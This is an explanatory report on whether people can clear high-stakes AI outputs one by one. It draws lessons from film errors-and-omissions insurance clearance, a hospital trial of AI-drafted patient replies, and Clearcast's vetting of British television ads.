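# Human clearance of individual AI outputs: lessons from media errors-and-omissions review

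## What per-output clearance is and what it is meant to do

Per-output clearance means that a qualified person examines an individual output and must approve it before anyone releases it or acts on it. Film and television producers have worked this way for decades. In the United States, buyers of programmes began to require insurance against legal claims in the late 1960s, according to the magazine *VideoAge*'s introduction to an article by the producer and distributor Todd P. Leavitt. Insurers make a legal check of each production a condition of that cover. Many organisations now require a person to approve the drafts and proposed actions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way.

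A documentary is nearly edited and a distributor is ready to release it, but the distributor will not take the film without written proof of errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers legal claims arising from a work's content. To get the insurance, the producer must name a clearance lawyer, and both must agree to follow the insurer's clearance procedures. Insurers generally also want a lawyer's letter affirming that the film's title and unlicensed material are legally defensible. A lawyer for the insurer then reviews the application, and the entertainment lawyers Beer, Levy and Rosini tell producers to allow a week or two before cover is in place. According to Doc Society's *Your Safer Film Guide*, the insurer may not offer cover until "picture lock", when the edit is final.

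The medical case comes from UC San Diego Health, a hospital system that in 2023 tried out software for drafting replies to patients. When a patient sent a general question or asked about a refill, an AI model drafted a reply, typically in under a minute, and the physician could start from that draft or from a blank reply. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one exchange with a patient whose knee had improved but whose elbow hurt. The draft mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy referral. The physician kept the first sentence and rewrote the rest, explaining that x-rays would probably show little without an acute injury and that an examination should come first.

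In both cases, a person must look at each item and agree to it before it reaches the audience or the patient. The recorded agreement is the sign-off, by which a named person or body takes responsibility for the output. But the two checks differ greatly in pace. San Diego physicians with access to drafts typically spent about half a minute reading a message before starting to reply, and about a minute on the reply.

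### The four jobs of a sign-off

A sign-off can serve four purposes: finding the faults in an output, getting them corrected, recording what happened, and establishing who is responsible for the result. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision, including slowing the process down and protecting the dignity of the people affected. They stress that several of these roles are unrelated to accuracy, and that policymakers rarely state which role they want the person to play.

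Human review can find faults. *For the record*, a survey of voice technology in dentistry and other health care, cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has to notice what is not on the page.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, raises a more basic objection. When a general-purpose AI system does the analysis itself, a reviewer can identify an error only if they already know the correct analysis or work it out themselves, and working it out takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. A film lawyer largely avoids this problem, because they can check the licence for a photograph without redoing the filmmaker's work. Some AI output is just as easy to check. For example, anyone with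 a legal database can look up whether a cited case exists. But the objection fits the elbow message closely. The physician could improve on the draft because they already knew what an x-ray was likely to show.

Finding a fault achieves little if the reviewer cannot change the result. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had formal authority to override the category. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

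Some records prove much more than others. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which AI agents draft software architecture documents, a revision history shows every change between draft and approval and which reviewer asked for it. The San Diego system gave patients much less information. By default, replies included a line saying that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" a partly automatic message. In the elbow example, the AI draft already contained that line before the physician had touched it, so an unedited reply would have included it too unless someone deleted it.

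The *A-SAW* workflow treats signing as the act that transfers responsibility. Open-source software projects reason similarly. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) covers 118 project policies on AI, of which 88 require human oversight of each contribution because contributors should stay answerable for the code they submit.

Signing off on an output can make someone responsible for it even if nobody has read it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Wrong notices went out even though staff were formally responsible for reviewing each one. The EDPS recounts that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

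*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, calls this ceremonial review. In substantive review, the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning behind an output. The surveyed studies warn repeatedly that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the text is fluent enough. EU data protection guidelines make a comparable distinction. Under them, routine approval with no actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement, as Spain's data protection authority notes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because people use it to suggest safety without examining what the human achieves.

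### Other ways to supervise a system

An organisation can also test an AI system and approve it once, before deployment. That approval covers the system as tested. Providers keep updating their models, and the organisations that use them change the instructions and the documents the models draw on, so the system running a week later may not be the one that passed, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out. Per-output clearance does not depend on the system staying the same, because the reviewer looks at each output.

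Under monitoring, a supervisor watches the running system as a whole and steps in when something goes wrong, by which time some outputs may have taken effect. Practitioners often call per-output clearance "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop". Almost all the specialists interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that approval of each output is the current default, and many expected a gradual move to supervision as confidence in the systems grows. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then released step by step.

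A third possibility is to check a sample. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note, to help create 7,545 notes. They formally rated 356 of them, or 4.7%, for errors such as omissions and invented content, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. A sample like this can show roughly how often the tool makes errors and how serious they are. It cannot catch faults in the other 7,189 notes, which received only the attention the physician gave them during ordinary work.

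### Errors-and-omissions insurance

The production company normally buys E&O insurance. The policy protects the company and its staff, and the company adds its distributors and broadcasters as "additional insureds" because they may be sued for distributing a work they had no part in making. The law firm Venable (2017) warns that ordinary business liability policies typically exclude claims about content.

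Almost every licensing contract includes an indemnity, in which the producer promises to reimburse the buyer if someone sues. Distributors insist on the policy as well because the producer is typically a small company that one large judgment could bankrupt. Leavitt calls the indemnity "relatively empty" unless a party with money backs it. Big studios have that money and sometimes self-insure. For other producers, Beer and colleagues describe a typical distribution agreement as requiring three years of cover, with limits of at least $1 million per claim and $3 million in total and a deductible of no more than $25,000.

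Most of the claims are of four types:

- **Defamation:** a person or company alleges that the work made a false statement that damaged their reputation.
- **Copyright infringement:** the work includes someone's footage, music, photograph or writing without permission or a legal exception such as fair use. An honest mistake can lead here, for instance when a producer pays for a licence and the seller turns out not to own the rights.
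- **Invasion of privacy:** the work exposes someone's private life or, in some places, uses their name or face without consent.
- **Title claims:** someone objects to the name of the work. The insurer Chubb lists trade mark infringement by a production's title among the exposures of film companies. (The similar phrase "chain of title" refers to something else, the documents showing that every right in a work passed from its original owner to the producer.)

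Errors-and-omissions insurance covers inadvertent mistakes, so a producer who knowingly uses stolen footage isn't covered. Even an unsuccessful claim can be expensive. In Tokio Marine HCC's *From script to screen* (2025), an underwriter describes a documentary producer who used a photographer's images without permission. The producer had a good legal defence, but it still cost more than $75,000 to run. A clearance reviewer therefore looks for anything likely to attract a claim, whether or not it is unlawful.

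The insurer is an outside party that reads the application before release and loses money if the check was poor. *VideoAge* remarks in its introduction to Leavitt that insurers sell the cover only to producers who don't need it. The San Diego arrangement had no such outside party, and the physician was the last person to read the medical reply before the patient did.

### Misses, false alarms and review capacity

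To compare these checks, it helps to treat the reviewer as someone searching for a signal, which psychologists call a signal detection task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies this idea to people who oversee AI systems. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 outputs, 5 of which contain a fault.

| | Reviewer stops or corrects it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
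|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | 3 (found) | 2 (misses) | 5 |
| Sound output | 5 (false alarms) | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

A miss is a fault that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer stops or changes for no good reason. The detection rate, written *d*, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. Here, *d* = 3/5, or 60%. Faults made up 5% of the outputs before review and about 2% of those approved (2 out of 92).

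The share of correct decisions is a poor guide to whether the check works. This reviewer got 93 out of 100 right, but someone who approved everything unread would get 95 right with a detection rate (*d*) of zero. Stopping all 100 outputs would raise *d* to 100% but cause 95 false alarms. Real reviewers work between these extremes, and Crootof and colleagues note that efforts to catch more true cases typically produce more false alarms too.

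Review capacity, *C*, is the number of hours reviewers have in a given period to check outputs at the required depth. If a proper check takes five minutes, 100 outputs need eight hours and twenty minutes. A clinic with five hours a week can properly check 60 of them. It could check all 100 in three minutes each, but those checks would be shallower, and *d* may well fall.

Demand for those hours can grow quickly. Messages written by patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to a study in the medical journal *JAMA* reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). AI drafts do not necessarily free up time to answer them. In the 2023 San Diego trial, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that drafts were associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time and no statistically significant change in the time physicians spent replying.

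### High-stakes outputs

An AI output is high-stakes when an undetected error in it can cause serious or irreversible harm to a person, a case, a business or a public record. Medical advice to a patient, a court filing that relies on an invented precedent, and a published article that accuses someone of a crime can all meet that test. An action by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, can also meet it if the action deletes records or moves money. A suggested meeting time doesn't need a lawyer's approval. In its checklist on automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) similarly asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

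There is still a case for checking such outputs, even with better models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients and preferred those from two models that the hospital managed itself to those from its records software. They still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations, and the study concludes that a human must review replies before they go out. By definition, clearance must come from a qualified person, and a user who is asked to approve an AI agent's action may have no particular ability to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents commonly ask their own users for permission to proceed, which blurs the line between user and overseer.

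The question is whether people can oversee high-stakes AI outputs by clearing each one, as they do with films, at the volume and speed at which AI systems produce them. Insurers' documents, contract terms and regulations show what reviewers are supposed to do. Operating records indicate roughly how much reviewers handle, and case reports show the errors they missed that somebody later discovered. Experiments can measure *d* directly by planting known faults, and field observation shows how people check when it is their ordinary job. Mathematical models relate *d* and *C* to the number of faults that get through, and tests of alternatives show whether checking fewer outputs can work as well.

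## What insurers and clearance reviewers check

Clearance of a film begins with a reading of the script and continues, at least on paper, until the first public showing. Research companies look for names and titles that could cause trouble, rights specialists ask owners for permission, and a lawyer judges what they have found. An underwriter at the insurance company then decides whether to offer cover and on what terms, working mostly from the producer's answers on an application form.

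### From the script to the lawyer's review

For a fiction film, the first document is usually a script report, also called a clearance report. A researcher checks every character, business, product, artwork and song in the script against outside records. Anne Marie Murphy, who founded the research company Eastern Script in 1993, says in Filmmakers Collaborative's *Introducing Eastern Script* (2020) that her researchers look for possible defamation, invasion of privacy, trade mark and copyright problems, and inaccurate comments, and tell the producer whether each item is clear to use. According to IndieClear's undated web page *Script Clearance Research*, that company also suggests a way around each problem, but its report is not a legal opinion and the production's lawyer should review it.

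A script report covers only what is in the script, but during filming a set decorator may hang a poster or an actor may improvise a line about a real company. The World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 guide, *Rights Clearance*, therefore advises producers to update the report through filming and editing. The organization also wants screenwriters to note in their scripts whether each character is real, invented or a composite, and which book, article or interview they used for each real event. These notes matter because a search of names will not reveal that a fictional surgeon is based on a real one, and usually only the writer knows.

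When the report flags an item, the producer can license it, replace it, use it differently or keep it unchanged without permission. WIPO leaves that decision to the producer, who carries the risk. A flagged problem can therefore reach the screen even if the researcher did the job perfectly.

The title report is a separate search for earlier uses of the film's name. Eastern Script searches films, television, books, plays, songs, articles and domain names, as well as copyright and trade mark registrations. Murphy says some of these registrations might not turn up in an ordinary internet search. She also says it isn't uncommon for a client to read the report, give up on the title and come back for a second search. A match doesn't settle whether the title is safe, so the producer discusses that with a lawyer. Documentaries need a title report too, although Murphy says they don't need a script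 report.

If the film adapts an existing work, somebody has to establish that the people who sold the rights owned them. A copyright report lists the registrations and recorded transfers. A lawyer can compare these with the contracts and write a chain-of-title opinion, which financiers, distributors and insurers may all request, according to Pegg's *Chain of Title Opinions & Affidavits*. The search can reveal a missing transfer, or a contract that let an earlier buyer make a film but not resell that right. Older American copyrights can also cause trouble because they ran for two terms, and the second could belong to the author's heirs even if the author had sold the first. The insurer QBE asks producers, in *The Solution Application* (2015), about any material copyrighted in the United States before 1978. Paper records are much less help against someone who never had a contract, such as a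 writer who says that the producer stole an idea.

Reviewers next check releases, in which people agree to appear, and licences, in which owners agree to the use of their material. A single item can need several. Every recorded song has one copyright in the composition and another in the recording, and different people often own them. A film clip can involve more rights holders. WIPO's *Annex II*, a checklist of the minimum paperwork for E&O insurance, has an entry for clips that includes the clip's owner, its writers, and the composers and performers of any music in it.

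A lawyer who reviews the reports, contracts and edited film together can notice problems that a name search would miss, such as two truthful interviews cut together in a way that makes an innocent person look guilty. For productions about actual events, the *Multimedia Production E&O Application* (2011), a form that producers return to an insurance broker, recommends checking that the author used primary sources, such as court transcripts and newspaper reports of the time, rather than someone else's book. Makers of true-crime programmes for the Discovery channels face more detailed questions. According to the *UK Production Handbook* (2024), which the insurance broker Aon prepared for those producers, they must state whether the courts have finished with every case in the programme, whether they are revealing new information, and whether a lawyer will clear each episode both during production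 and at final cut.

### The Hiscox procedures and how they compare

The insurer Hiscox sets out its expectations in twelve points, on an undated web page and in its *Producer's E&O Application* (April 2011). The points are in no obvious order, so the table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Points | What the producer and the lawyer should be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the underlying work | 1, 11, 12 | They have traced every work behind the film and obtained the rights. Whoever controls the renewal term of an older copyright has agreed. Every earlier transfer lets the producer use the material and pass the rights on. |
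| Permission for what appears in the film | 2, 5, 6, 7 | Written agreements cover scripts, quotations, music, recordings, clips and featured props, in all media and markets. For a clip, the performers and the owners of its music have also agreed. |
| People and names | 3, 4 | A qualified libel lawyer has cleared anything potentially defamatory and any fair use. Somebody has checked the names of fictional characters and businesses. The producer has made all the recommended changes. |
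| Ideas from outsiders | 8 | Nobody has sent the producer a similar script or idea uninvited. If someone has, the producer has a process for dealing with it and, where appropriate, a signed document giving up any claim. |
| Later developments | 9, 10 | The producer reports new problems as soon as they arise, and clears DVD extras in the same way as the film. |

The points about people and names go further than the others because they require the producer to have acted on the advice as well as obtained it. QBE likewise asks whether the producer has made the changes suggested in the script report. So, of the four jobs of a sign-off, insurers pay attention to correcting faults as well as finding them.

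The *Multimedia Production E&O Application*, also dated April 2011, has fourteen points, most of them on the same subjects, but gives more space to people and places. It calls for a written release from any recognisable living person, unless they are part of a crowd or appear only briefly in the background. It also calls for releases from the owners of distinctive buildings, businesses and products. The release should let the producer edit the footage, change the order of questions and answers, and fictionalise events. The list also includes two checks that Hiscox doesn't state explicitly: reading the script before production starts and previewing the finished work before the public sees it.

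But the form describes the list as a guide, and an applicant can submit the form with quite large gaps in the clearance. Applicants can answer "None" when listing the legal risks for which they have screened the production, and again when giving the type of lawyer. The underwriter learns of the gaps from these answers and can then decide what to do about them. Hiscox's 2011 form has a stricter-sounding question, on whether the clearance lawyer has at least five years of relevant experience in media law.

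The 18 December 2024 edition of the Discovery handbook reprints the twelve Hiscox points almost word for word. Its application is also a Hiscox form, so this is evidence that one insurer's checklist has lasted more than thirteen years, not that different insurers arrived at the same list independently.

The questions accompanying the list have changed more than the list itself. Aon asks about graffiti and street art, which the 2011 Hiscox form does not mention. A qualified lawyer is supposed to review the final cut, though Discovery can agree in writing to do it instead for productions outside the United States. A producer who expects to rely on fair use must attach a clip log and a legal opinion from an outside lawyer.

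### How the cover depends on the check

The simplest link between clearance and insurance is the title report. According to *Multimedia Production E&O (Occurrence Basis)*, a web page by the broker Supple-Merrill & Driscoll with a 2022 copyright date, policies exclude claims about a film's title unless the producer submits a title report and the insurer approves it. Discovery's producers, however, must include a title report with a legal opinion in every application.

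Insurers also ask about known problems. In the 2011 *Producer’s E&O Application*, Hiscox asks whether the applicant knows of any problem "likely to lead to" a loss or claim, and excludes claims arising from anything the applicant knew about. The Discovery handbook has broader wording that covers any circumstance with "some possibility" of a financial loss, and the exclusion applies to whatever the producer disclosed or should have disclosed.

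Once a researcher has flagged a mural in the clearance report, the producer knows about it. A producer who then keeps the mural without permission may have to tell the insurer and lose cover for any claim over it. The declarations on the forms discourage producers from avoiding this by not looking, because the person signing states that they made a proper or reasonable inquiry before answering.

Applicants promise less about clearance than the procedures suggest. Hiscox's procedures tell the producer and the lawyer to "make certain" that nothing in the production could give rise to a claim, which nobody could guarantee. In the Hiscox form, the applicant promises only to use diligence in finding out whether any material violates someone's rights, and best efforts to get written warranties from the people who supply it. Applicants who use the multimedia form promise best efforts to follow procedures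 "the same or similar" to the attached list. An insurer could hardly ask for more, because if the producer guaranteed a film free of faults, every valid claim would break the guarantee and the policy would be worthless. The policy covers mistakes that remain after a serious attempt to find them. However, effort is harder to verify than a result, particularly years later.

A producer who gives false answers can lose the whole policy. In 2011, Hiscox reserved the right to rescind the policy (cancel it as if it had never existed) if the application was intentionally untrue in some material respect, or if the applicant failed to pass on important new information before the contract was concluded. The declaration in the Discovery handbook omits the word "intentionally", so an honest but important error could be enough. Under the 2011 multimedia form, the insurer can also rescind over any incorrect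 statement of a material fact. These forms serve different markets, and the difference between the two Hiscox versions may not reflect a general tightening of terms.

The duty to report continues after the application. If the producer or the lawyer learns of something new, they must tell Hiscox in writing, and Hiscox may then limit the cover at its discretion. Reporting a late discovery can therefore reduce the producer's protection just when it looks most useful, but this also gives the producer a strong reason to fix the problem before release.

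### When a lawyer's letter replaces a licence

For years, the safest evidence that a filmmaker could use somebody else's footage was a licence from the owner. American law also allows some uses without permission, known as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the filmmaker took, and the effect on the original's market. A documentary that shows a few seconds of an advertisement to criticise it may well qualify. But no official certifies fair use in advance, and only a court can finally decide whether a use qualifies.

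In November 2005, the Los Angeles Times article *Copyright isn't the last word* described insurers as reluctant to cover a film unless the producer had licensed all the material. Pat Aufderheide, who directed the Center for Social Media at American University, gave the newspaper the example of *Eyes on the Prize*, an acclaimed public television documentary that was no longer accessible because its licences had lasted only five years. In her view, much of the licensed material should have counted as fair use. According to the Center for Media & Social Impact, the insurance broker Debra Kozee recalled that insurers had covered fair use material only in very rare cases and at a much higher premium.

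Filmmakers agreed on what they considered reasonable practice, though the law did not change. In 2005, several of their organisations launched the *Documentary Filmmakers' Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use*, which describes common situations and the limits that filmmakers should respect in each. Aufderheide, whose centre published the statement, describes what happened next in the International Documentary Association's *Fair Use Put to Good Use*. In autumn 2006, Kozee, the law professor Peter Jaszi and a television executive arranged meetings with insurers. Kozee then tried to find cover for Byron Hurt's documentary *Hip Hop: Beyond Beats and Rhymes*, which quotes many music videos. Several insurers were interested, and all wanted a lawyer's letter on fair use. Jaszi wrote one, and AIG covered the film.

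Between January and May 2007, the four insurers that American documentary makers used most (AIG, MediaPro, ChubbPro and OneBeacon) all announced that they would cover fair-use claims. MediaPro, Aon's media insurer, had the most elaborate arrangement. *Fair Use Project Helps Launch Breakthrough Initiative For Documentary Filmmakers* (Gelman, 2007) describes how Stanford Law School's Fair Use Project would agree before release to defend, free of charge, certain filmmakers who followed the statement. Where it couldn't promise that, other lawyers would offer favourable rates. The insurer would cover the liability if the defence failed. MediaPro also required a complete shot list. According to the entertainment lawyer Donaldson, who helped to set up the MediaPro scheme, the other companies asked only for an opinion letter, and Chubb expected to accept letters from a panel of more than 50 lawyers.

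People in the industry disagreed about how new this was. Donaldson and others welcomed a change in practice, and Insurance Journal's *Media professionals want to know* (2007) called MediaPro's policy a breakthrough. But Ken Goldstein, who managed media liability insurance at Chubb, told the trade magazine Rough Notes that MediaPro was reaffirming a doctrine that had existed for some time, and that Chubb had previously been willing, in principle, to consider such claims. Both accounts can be true, because an insurer that considers requests one by one, after long negotiation, is of little use to a filmmaker with a small budget and a deadline.

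The procedure today is much the same. The filmmaker lists every unlicensed clip, and a lawyer watches each one in context and judges it against the legal factors. New Media Rights, which gives filmmakers legal help, says this usually happens between the rough cut and the final cut, when the clips are in place but the editor can still shorten or remove one. QBE wants the letter to state that the lawyer has reviewed the final production and the use of the clips. The Discovery procedures require an outside media lawyer to confirm that, in the lawyer's "reasonable opinion", the use would qualify.

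The letter doesn't bind the copyright owner, who can still sue, or the court, which can disagree. It is a qualified person's prediction, and the insurer agrees to bear the loss if the prediction is wrong. A licence requires no legal judgement about fairness. Insurers therefore moved from a rule that was easy to check but expensive to follow to one that depends on how well a professional judges fairness. Aufderheide credits the statement with saving $400,000 in licence costs on a single film, *Wanderlust*, although she was one of the statement's sponsors and had an interest in its success.

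This is probably the closest film clearance comes to the sign-off many people want for AI outputs, because a named expert's judgement allows the work to be released. But the expert examines a finished film, working from a list of its doubtful passages, applies the field's written standard, and must satisfy an insurer that can reject the expert's letter.

### What the reports cost and how long they take

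The easiest prices to find for conventional script reports come from a competitor, Prescene, which sells AI-generated reports. On a web page with a 2026 copyright date, Prescene puts the industry standard at $15 a page, or at least $1,800 for a feature film, with a wait of seven days or more. Its own report costs a flat $199 and takes two minutes. Prescene has a reason to make its competitors look slow and expensive, so these figures are better used as a rough guide than as an average. Public prices for title reports are harder to find, and Murphy quotes no fee or turnaround for either of Eastern Script's products.

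Getting permission usually takes longer than finding out that it is needed. WIPO warns that licensing one song can take much more than eight weeks. The Rights Workshop's *Clearance Guide with Fees & Rates* (2022) lists the company's fees for each copyright holder, split into two phases. For music, the company charges $300 to find the owner and negotiate, and another $300 to handle the contract. For a photograph or logo, each phase costs $200. The owner's licence fee is extra. General consultation starts at $350 an hour.

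The insurance application is quick if everything else is in order. Winnie Wong, a broker, allows at least three to five days in an undated article for the International Documentary Association. She submits the producer's résumé, a script, synopsis or recording of the film, copies of standard contracts and a current title report, and then argues the producer's case to the underwriter. In her experience, unresolved clearance problems delay the application more than anything else.

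### An invented scene

Suppose a feature film includes a scene, about a page long, in which Dr Martin Hale, a heart surgeon in Pittsburgh, meets a colleague in the Blue Lantern Café and admits that he altered a patient's records. A pop song is playing on the radio. A large mural is visible through the window, and a newspaper on the table has the headline "Surgeon Faces Inquiry".

The surgeon is the most serious problem, because the script accuses him of misconduct. A researcher would search medical directories and other listings for a Martin Hale practising in or near the city. If there is one, the obvious solution is to change the name, which costs nothing while the film is still a script. After filming, the actors may have to record the line again. A new name is not always enough, because the definition of "living persons" in the multimedia form includes thinly disguised versions of real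 people, and people whom viewers could identify from the setting or the other characters. If the writer borrowed the plot from a real scandal at a Pittsburgh hospital, the script report might mark the new name as clear while the surgeon involved remained easy to recognise. The lawyer would need the writer's annotations to spot the connection.

The café falls under point 4 of the Hiscox procedures, which covers business names. If Pittsburgh has a real Blue Lantern, the production can rename the café or ask the owner's permission. Under the multimedia form, the production would need a release from the owner to film inside a distinctive real café, regardless of the name.

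The researcher can do little about the song until someone chooses one, and Wong notes that productions usually deal with music only after filming. The producer then needs a licence from the owner of the composition and another from the owner of the recording. If each has a single owner, the Rights Workshop charges $1,200, or $600 per owner. The licence fees are extra and, according to WIPO's *Rights assessed during clearance*, depend on factors such as how long the song plays and where the film will circulate. If the owners refuse or ask too much, the producer can commission a new song, provided that the composer also gives a warranty of originality.

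The mural may not be in the script if, for example, the location manager found a café across the street from it. The script report then won't list it, and the next chance to catch it is on set or when someone reviews the footage. Some countries have copyright exceptions for works that stand permanently in public places, but their scope varies, so whether the mural needs clearance depends on where the film will be shown. The producer can ask the artist for a licence, for which the Rights Workshop would charge $400, or the director can move the camera.

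An invented headline in an invented newspaper is fairly safe once somebody has checked the paper's name. The risk arises if the props department pastes the headline over a real front page, because the camera may also pick up a real photograph, part of an article and a newspaper's logo. Hiscox's second point requires written agreements for featured copyrighted props, and an unrelated person in the photograph might object to appearing under a headline about a surgeon's inquiry.

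At the quoted rate, a script report on this page would cost about $15. Clearing the song and the mural would cost $1,600 before any licence fees and could take months. Software like Prescene's can speed up the search, but it can't get a music publisher to reply, and someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

### Whose word the insurer relies on

The underwriter learns much about a film from its producer. The 2011 Hiscox application required the form itself, the budget summary, a detailed synopsis and, where relevant, the title report, but not a copy of the film. The underwriter therefore often judges the producer's description of the clearance and may never examine the film. The title report comes from an outside company and the opinion letter from a lawyer with a professional reputation, so both are stronger evidence than a ticked box, although the producer normally hires the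 company and the lawyer. The clearest exception to this reliance on the producer is that Discovery, which will broadcast the programme, has the option to review the final cut itself.

Blank forms and procedures are good evidence of what insurers require but poor evidence of what producers do, because a producer can tick "Yes" after a careful legal review or a hurried conversation, and the form looks the same. Insurers penalise false answers by cancelling policies or excluding claims, but usually only after a complaint gives them a reason to look. Similarly, a hospital or law firm may have a written policy that a qualified person reads every AI draft, but finding out how much reading takes place requires records of the work.

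## How much reviewers clear and how many errors surface later

Film insurers publish almost nothing about how often a cleared work leads to a claim. The International Risk Management Institute's *Intellectual Property and Media Liability Market Survey* (2025) has tables on insurers' limits, deductibles, exclusions and rules for reporting claims, but none on how many policyholders claim. *Claims examples*, from the media insurer AXIS, mixes real cases with composites and hypothetical ones, so counting them would be pointless. A media insurance claims supervisor writes in the American Bar Association's *Writers Beware* that editors catch most problematic content before publication. Representatives of legal publishers also discussed claims with the supervisor, but none would talk on the record.

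The nearest public figures are about libel suits against news organisations. Norwick (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of Contemporary Libel Litigation*, asked 16 large American news organisations about every libel suit that a lawyer had brought against them since 2009. They reported 246, or roughly one a year for each organisation. The organisations won 75% of the 177 motions that could have ended a case before trial. But Norwick doesn't count how many articles and programmes they published, so we can't calculate the rate of suits per item. A lawsuit also doesn't prove a fault, and when the parties settle, a court may never decide whether there was one.

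British broadcast advertising is much better documented. Reviewers clear advertisements one by one before broadcast, and a separate regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), rules on complaints afterwards and publishes its decisions.

### How Clearcast handles an advertisement

British broadcasters' licences require that their advertising not mislead, harm or offend. The largest commercial broadcasters own a company called Clearcast, which checks television ads against the UK Code of Broadcast Advertising. Clearcast's *About Clearance & Regulation* says the company is not a regulator and shares the broadcasters' interest in getting ads on air. If the Advertising Standards Authority later upholds a complaint, Clearcast withdraws its approval and the ad comes off air, or moves to a later hour if timing was the only problem.

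The advertiser's agency first submits a script that includes every spoken word, a description of the pictures and all on-screen text. It must also supply evidence for the ad's claims. According to Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance*, web links and press releases are not acceptable. A senior person at the advertiser can sign a document supporting a simple claim, but a scientific claim needs much more documentation. Clearcast may send difficult claims to outside specialists. In 2022, 18 specialists carried out 594 consultations, mostly about cosmetics and skincare (Clearcast, 2023). Clearcast (2022) tells advertisers that a second member of staff also reads each script before the agency gets feedback.

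The agency then films the ad and can submit a rough cut, which can save an expensive correction later. The clearance staff meet at 10 o'clock each morning to watch the latest submissions. They check that the small print is large enough and stays on screen long enough to read, and look for problems that weren't apparent in the script. Software tests the final version for flashing images and sound levels, and a Clearcast executive gives the final approval. An agency that changes an approved ad has to submit it again, according to Clearcast's *Clearance FAQs & Support*.

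Clearcast can also approve an ad with restrictions, such as keeping it away from children's programmes or allowing it only after 7.30pm or 9pm. Agencies can appeal to a meeting of senior staff and then to a committee of broadcasters. Clearcast completes its check before an ad runs, except when a broadcast is imminent. It can then give provisional clearance, which lets the ad run while staff finish checking it.

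### Turnaround and staff time

Clearcast's *Service Levels (SLAs) for Clearing Ads* sets a target of responding to 85% of scripts within three working days and 95% of filmed ads within two. The company met both targets in 2022. The whole process takes two to three weeks on average, according to Clearcast's *Clearance FAQs*, because agencies often need to revise a script or find more evidence.

Clearcast's 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of staff time per item. It had 33 people clearing ads. If each worked 220 days of seven and a half hours, the team worked about 54,450 hours that year. Clearcast received 25,076 scripts and 55,445 videos, so the average was about 40 minutes for each. The same hours divided by the 30,501 ads it cleared come to about an hour and three quarters per ad. These averages include time spent on emails and meetings but leave out the work of the consultants and the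 operations staff.

Watching the ads takes little of that time. Clearcast's *All things ad clearance in 2023* (2024) estimates that the videos submitted that year added up to 481 hours, assuming 30 seconds each. Even if ten people watched every video, viewing would take less than a tenth of the team's hours, so most of the work must be reading scripts, examining evidence and corresponding with agencies. The San Diego physicians, by comparison, typically spent about a minute and a half reading and answering a patient's message.

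Broadcasters pay for standard clearance, so it has no market price. But Clearcast charges £660 plus tax for a fast-track service that covers the script, rough cut and final version. In September 2026, it also started selling expert reviews of digital ads, alongside an AI pre-screening tool. An expert review costs £350 plus tax, according to The Media Leader's *Clearcast expands into digital advertising with AI pre-screening tools and services*. Buyers therefore seem to value careful review of a short ad at hundreds of pounds, though these prices may differ from Clearcast's costs, and the fast-track fee includes a premium for speed.

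### The record from 2021 to 2025

The table combines Clearcast's annual figures with the ASA's rulings on television ads. An upheld ruling means the ASA found a breach in an ad.

| Year | Scripts | Filmed ads seen | Final ads approved | TV rulings | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 28,400 | over 57,800 | not given | 39 | 25 |
| 2022 | 25,076 | 55,445 | 30,501 | 39 | 22 |
| 2023 | 24,740 | 57,720 | not given | 31 | 19 |
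| 2024 | 26,041 | 48,562 | over 30,000 | not given | 13 |
| 2025 | over 26,000 | over 103,000 | not given | 21 | 15 |

The 2024 figures come from *2024*, Clearcast's review of its year. The rulings for 2021 and 2025 come from the ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres*, a short yearly comparison of the ASA's decisions with reviewers' advice. For 2021, Clearcast counts 24 upheld ads, while the ASA counts 25 upheld rulings.

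Radio has a separate clearance service, run by the industry body Radiocentre. It reviewed 36,476 scripts in 2024, and the ASA upheld complaints against six radio ads, according to Radiocentre's *The ASA report is out*. The ASA again upheld complaints against six in 2025.

In 2019, the ASA upheld 33 complaints against television ads, more than twice as many as in 2025. Clearance may have improved, but the ASA may also have shifted its attention to other media. In 2025, it investigated 3,124 non-broadcast cases and only 71 broadcast cases, according to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*.

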